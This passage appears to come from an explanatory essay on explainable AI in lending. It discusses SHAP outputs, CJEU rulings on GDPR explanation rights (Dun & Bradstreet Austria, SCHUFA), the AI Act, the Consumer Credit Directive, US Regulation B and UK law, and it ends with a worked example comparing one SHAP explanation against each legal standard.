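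Problems arise when an organisation gives everyone the output of an explanation tool that suits its engineers. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a medical system with SHAP explanations that 112 clinicians and developers evaluated. The developers wanted to see how the model worked, while the clinicians wanted the reasons to make clinical sense. These aims conflict when the model has learned something that makes no clinical sense, as the pneumonia models did with asthma. Showing only plausible reasons would satisfy the clinicians but hide the cases that the developers needed to see.

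Managers also seem to want explanations when deciding whether to override an AI. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports on another survey commissioned by SAS, of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Their most common reason for overriding an AI's decision was that it was not explained well enough, and they gave this reason more than twice as often as they said the decision was wrong. If that is why they override decisions, better explanations would make them do so less. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the decisions they now override are bad, which the survey does not show.

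### Learning from refusals

The employment service could wait to see who found work, but a bank can't learn as much about the applicants it would otherwise refuse unless it lends to some of them.

Suppose the lender with 20,000 applicants, whose neural network refuses half of them, gives loans to 200 of the refused applicants, chosen at random. Before it lends, loan officers review the 200 files, half with explanations and half without, and record whether they would have overruled each refusal. On the earlier assumptions, about 2,555 of the 10,000 refused applicants (26%) would default if given loans, so about 51 of the 200 would default. At €2,000 per default, this would cost the lender about €102,000, less the interest from the 149 who repay.

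The bank would then know the default rate among refused applicants to within about six percentage points, a useful check on the model. It would also have its first real evidence on whether explanations help its officers recognise a wrong refusal, though with 100 files in each group only a difference of about 20 points or more would be reliably detectable. The main objection is the harm to the 51 people who end up with debts they cannot pay. The bank could reduce this harm by offering smaller loans and choosing only applicants close to the cut-off, whose refusals are also the most worth reviewing.

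## What courts and statutes require organisations to explain

A bank may owe explanations to the applicants it refuses even if those explanations don't help its loan officers. The duty differs between the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, and the statutes do not name LIME, SHAP or any other tool. The EU's highest court ruled on what such an explanation must contain in a case that began with a dispute over a cheap phone contract in Austria.

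### The refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the court papers call CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment that she was not creditworthy enough, made by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a company that sells credit assessments.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to this information when automated decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that its method was a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK her score and that certain social and demographic facts about her had equal weight, but the court found that she could not work out from this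 how D&B had reached the score.

D&B then disclosed nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had enough information. She appealed to the Administrative Court of Vienna, which asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula assigned to each fact about her, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

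The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because D&B had sent CK information showing her credit standing as very good, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

In 2022 the court referred many questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). It asked how much detail "meaningful" information needs, and whether CK must receive enough to challenge the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". It asked whether she must be able to verify the information herself, and what should happen if the information contains trade secrets or other people's data. It also asked whether Austria could keep a rule that generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a trade secret.

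### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) begins by examining the word "meaningful", which is translated differently across the official versions of the GDPR. The Dutch version asks for useful information, the Romanian for relevant information and the Spanish for significant information, while the English and German words can also mean understandable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an accurate explanation would fall short if it were useless to the recipient or if she could not understand it.

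The judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the credit profile. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used. It must also be concise, intelligible and easy to access, and a company cannot refuse to give one on the grounds that its system is complicated. The judges derived these requirements from the purpose of the right, which is to let people state their view of an automated decision and contest it. People cannot do either properly without knowing the reasons for the decision.

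D&B could not comply simply by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither would be short and clear enough. A bank therefore could not satisfy the ruling by publishing its five hundred trees. A lender with an interpretable model should find this duty much easier to meet. The judges objected to complexity, and a ten-line scorecard with the applicant's total beside it would be both the formula and a short explanation of the result.

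For profiling like CK's, the judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept information on how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judgment does not use that term, and it is the closest the judgment comes to recommending a technique. Because it is only a suggestion, a national court could decide in another case that the applicant needs more.

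Such a sentence might also help CK question her score, which D&B would not welcome. The expert's examples of the data behind the score were date of birth, address and sex. Suppose that CK would have passed at another address. It would be unreasonable to expect her to move to get a phone contract, but she could ask why her address counted against her and whether it was a proxy for something that the law forbids companies to consider.

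The judges only partly granted CK's wish to verify the explanation. They did not add a separate check to the right to an explanation, because the general right of access in Article 15 already lets her see the data about her and check that they are correct. But if the "actual" assessment differed from the one D&B had shown her, the company would have to explain the difference. She did not get other people's scores, which would have let her test the explanation without trusting the company.

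The judges rejected both the company's and Austria's approaches to trade secrets. A company that thinks the answer contains a trade secret or another person's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. A country cannot decide this in advance with a rule that trade secrets normally take priority. The company can still withhold its formula from the applicant if the authority or court agrees, but it can no longer decide this alone, as the seller of COMPAS did when Glenn Rodriguez wanted to know how much an error had raised his score.

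### When a score is itself a decision

D&B sold a score to the company that refused the contract. A seller in that position can argue that it makes no decisions and so has none to explain. The CJEU paused CK's case in December 2022 while it considered this argument in another case, which it decided a year later.

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a German applicant was refused a loan after the bank received her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but would not disclose the weights. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. Without this rule, the applicant might get an explanation from neither company, because the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score,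 and the agency, which does know, could say that the bank made the decision.

"Strongly" has no numerical threshold. According to the German court, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan, which is easy to classify. A bank that approves a third of its low scorers after reading their files would be much harder to classify. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU left the German court to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal and, if so, whether German law allowed such a decision and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's other requirements.

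The ruling places the duty to explain on the company with access to the model. This matters for explanation tools because a bank that buys a score may be unable to run SHAP on the model that produced it, but the agency can.

### Two newer European rights

The GDPR right applies only when a decision is automated or when someone relies strongly on an automated score. Two newer laws also cover decisions in which a person plays a larger part.

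Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output (current text in the European Commission's *Article 86*). The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* by the trade body Leaseurope.

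The date from which people can use this right is less clear. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in another chapter, so that article should apply from the Act's general starting date, which *Article 113* still gives as 2 August 2026. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual that predates the amendments, gives the same date.

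An applicant who relies on Article 86 today may nevertheless fail. The right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply yet; the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists them among the rules that start in December 2027. The amended Act also largely exempts operators of high-risk systems in service before that date, unless the design changes significantly afterwards, though public authorities must make their systems comply by August 2030. Even after December 2027, a bank might therefore argue that the Act does not cover an old credit model whose design has not changed significantly.

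Article 18(8) of the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive is more useful to a borrower now, because member states have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer makes the final decision. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The directive excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000.

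### The American duty to give reasons

US law requires less explanation but covers more refusals. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give specific principal reasons, whether a neural network or a bank manager made the decision. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) quotes the rule as saying that the reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored". America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* adds that a lender cannot merely cite its internal standards or say the applicant's score was too low.

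A lender also cannot tick the closest reason on a standard form if it doesn't match the actual reason. The official commentary, which CustomsMobile reproduces, gives the example of a lender that considers references from banks but ignores those from finance companies. That lender has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would also cover the finance company references it ignored.

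But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The commentary lets the lender list "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. An applicant can usually guess that it was. If the lender uses an opaque model, she might guess wrongly, because such a model can lower someone's score for an attribute that most people would think favourable.

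The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that writes Regulation B, issued two circulars applying these rules to complex models. In the first, in 2022, it told lenders that they may not use a complex algorithm if it leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2022). Read literally, this is stricter than anything in the bank supervisors' guidance, because a model that nobody can explain would be unusable for credit decisions. In the second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), it said that lenders using AI often could not rely on the checklist of reasons in the agency's sample forms.

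The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. They were among 67 documents that the agency withdrew together because it no longer wanted to issue guidance of this kind. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), points out that the notice did not question the content of any of them. The duty to give accurate reasons never depended on the circulars, so lenders still cannot use a model's opacity as an excuse, even though the agency has withdrawn its explicit statement to that effect.

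*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), a column by the head of a company that sells risk-management tools to lenders, describes a "Circular 2026-03" of 5 May 2026. Its number and content are so close to those of the withdrawn Circular 2022-03 that the reference may be an error. The lender's duty is the same whether or not the new circular exists.

*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, lists three changes that the CFPB made to Regulation B, in effect since 21 July 2026. None concerns the statement of reasons. The most important removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group. Opponents have sued, arguing that the statute itself allows such claims. Consumer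 Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and that written arguments continue into December 2026.

This change could make an accurate reason less useful to applicants. Suppose a refusal letter cites length of residence, and people from one ethnic group move house more often. Before July 2026, the letter could have given an applicant from that group her first clue that she had a claim under Regulation B. She still gets the letter, but unless the lawsuit against the change succeeds, she may have to show that the lender intended to discriminate. A list of influential inputs will rarely show that.

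### The United Kingdom since February 2026

The old UK rule, like the EU's, prohibited solely automated decisions with serious effects unless the person had consented, a contract made the decision necessary or a law authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that prohibition with a set of conditions. Organisations may now make such decisions on most lawful grounds, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity.

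The conditions are four safeguards that require the organisation to give the person information about the decision and to let her make representations about it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act does not specify how detailed the information must be, but the ICO tries to do so in its draft guidance. The person can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, because the UK kept that part of the right of access.

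CJEU judgments from after 2020 do not bind UK courts, but the courts may take them into account. A UK court interpreting the same words as the court in Vienna would probably find CK's case relevant. The SCHUFA ruling may carry less weight, since the UK statute now has its own test of whether a human was meaningfully involved. If a bank's loan officers meaningfully review each refusal, the four safeguards do not apply in the UK, whereas the new EU credit rules would still require the bank to explain the automated part.

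### One SHAP output against each standard

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 20%. The average applicant's estimate is 12%, and one applicant's is 31%. SHAP divides the gap of 19 percentage points between these two estimates as follows.

| Input | Her record | SHAP value, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of her credit limits in use | 78% | +9 |
| Late payments in the past year | One | +6 |
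| Time at current address | Eight months | +4 |
| Recent applications for credit | Four | +3 |
| Income | €31,000 | −2 |
| Twenty other inputs together | Not shown | −1 |

Suppose also that the lender reruns the model with her credit use at 50%, and the estimate falls to 19%, so she passes. She could not have learned this from the table, because subtracting the 9 points for credit use leaves 22%, which is still above the cut-off.

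| Legal standard | What the output supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Five inputs that the model used, and her values | The other twenty inputs, the cut-off, plain wording, and how different data would have changed the result |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Some of the main elements of the decision | The model's role, such as whether an officer could overrule it, and anything the officer considered |
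| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Part of the logic of the assessment | The risks of automated processing, its effect on the decision, and a review on request |
| US Regulation B | Four candidate reasons for the letter | Accurate wording, and evidence that these were the principal factors |
| UK safeguards | Part of the information about the decision | A way to make representations, reach a person and contest the result |

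The output fits the US duty best. The lender can turn the four positive values into four reasons and leave out income, which helped her. It must still be able to show that the tool identified the right factors. In the lending tests described earlier, LIME's reasons for complex models were barely better than random ones, so a lender that used them would risk naming factors that hardly affected the refusal.

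The same output would probably fail in Vienna if the lender sent it unchanged. The row for "twenty other inputs" hides most of the data the model used, and few applicants know what a SHAP value is. The words "actually applied" are also a problem, because SHAP calculated the 12% starting point and the nine points for credit use afterwards, by comparing the applicant with other people. The model did not add up those numbers to reach its estimate. To be accurate, the lender would have to say that the model compared her record with those of past borrowers and estimated her risk at 31%, and that these inputs did most to set her apart from the average applicant. With a full list of inputs and the sentence about 50% credit use, this might well be enough. A surrogate model would be harder to defend, because the lender did not apply its formula to anybody.

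Explanation tools cannot provide most of the items that the table lists under Article 86 and the UK safeguards, because these items are facts about the organisation, such as whether a loan officer read the file or who will take the applicant's call.

### Opposed interests

A lender that writes its own explanation has a motive to make the refusal look reasonable. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanation tools are unsuitable for meeting legal duties to explain, because the provider and the person demanding an explanation usually have opposed interests. The provider chooses the tool and its settings, and post-hoc explanations are so ambiguous that it can choose a convenient one without writing anything false.

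The refused applicant's table shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the lender doesn't want to mention how long she has lived at her address. It can limit the comparison group to people who have also lived at theirs for eight months, and interventional SHAP will give that input a value of zero. Her time at the address then disappears from the list of reasons, although the model and the decision are the same. The applicant cannot detect the change, because the figures still add up.

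An organisation and the person it makes a decision about sometimes have the same interests. A bank loses money when it refuses someone who would have repaid, so it has some reason to help her find a debt wrongly listed in her file, but much less reason to help her find discrimination. Bordt and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should discuss more openly what they want explanations to achieve, because other mechanisms could often achieve it better.

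In *How should AI decisions be explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examine several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, and reach a less sweeping conclusion. They find that each area requires explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully provide them. The main gaps are in correctness and in estimates of how confident one can be in an explanation. The SHAP example is consistent with this finding, since the same output nearly met the requirements of one statute but plainly did not meet those of another.

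Górski has brought the charge of "regulatory fiction" into the same debate. The charge would be fair against a law that lenders could satisfy with a plausible explanation that nobody checks. American law requires the reasons lenders give to be accurate, so the charge does not apply to the rule as written, but it could apply in practice if no agency compares lenders' letters with their models.

The reply to these critics is that even a poor explanation gives people something to check. CK's case supports this. D&B told her too little to explain anything, but the information presented her as a good credit risk, so the Vienna court could compare it with the refusal and see that something was wrong. Similarly, a US applicant whose letter cites a late payment can get a free copy of the credit report behind the refusal and look for that payment. Huang and Grote's standard, that an explanation should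 be good enough to trigger a review, requires little more than this.

Both sides can be right because they have different faults in mind. An applicant can check whether an explanation describes her own record correctly, whoever wrote it, but not whether it correctly describes how the model weighs that record. A self-interested lender has the most room to choose what to say about that weighing.

An outsider with access to the model could limit that leeway. Under the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets, an authority or a court already receives the protected information, and it could ask an expert to rerun the model with several reference groups and check whether the stated reasons change. But few applicants will get that far. CK won her case against D&B in October 2019, but she was still waiting to learn why she had been refused a phone contract for €10 a month when the CJEU sent its answers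 back to Vienna in February 2025.
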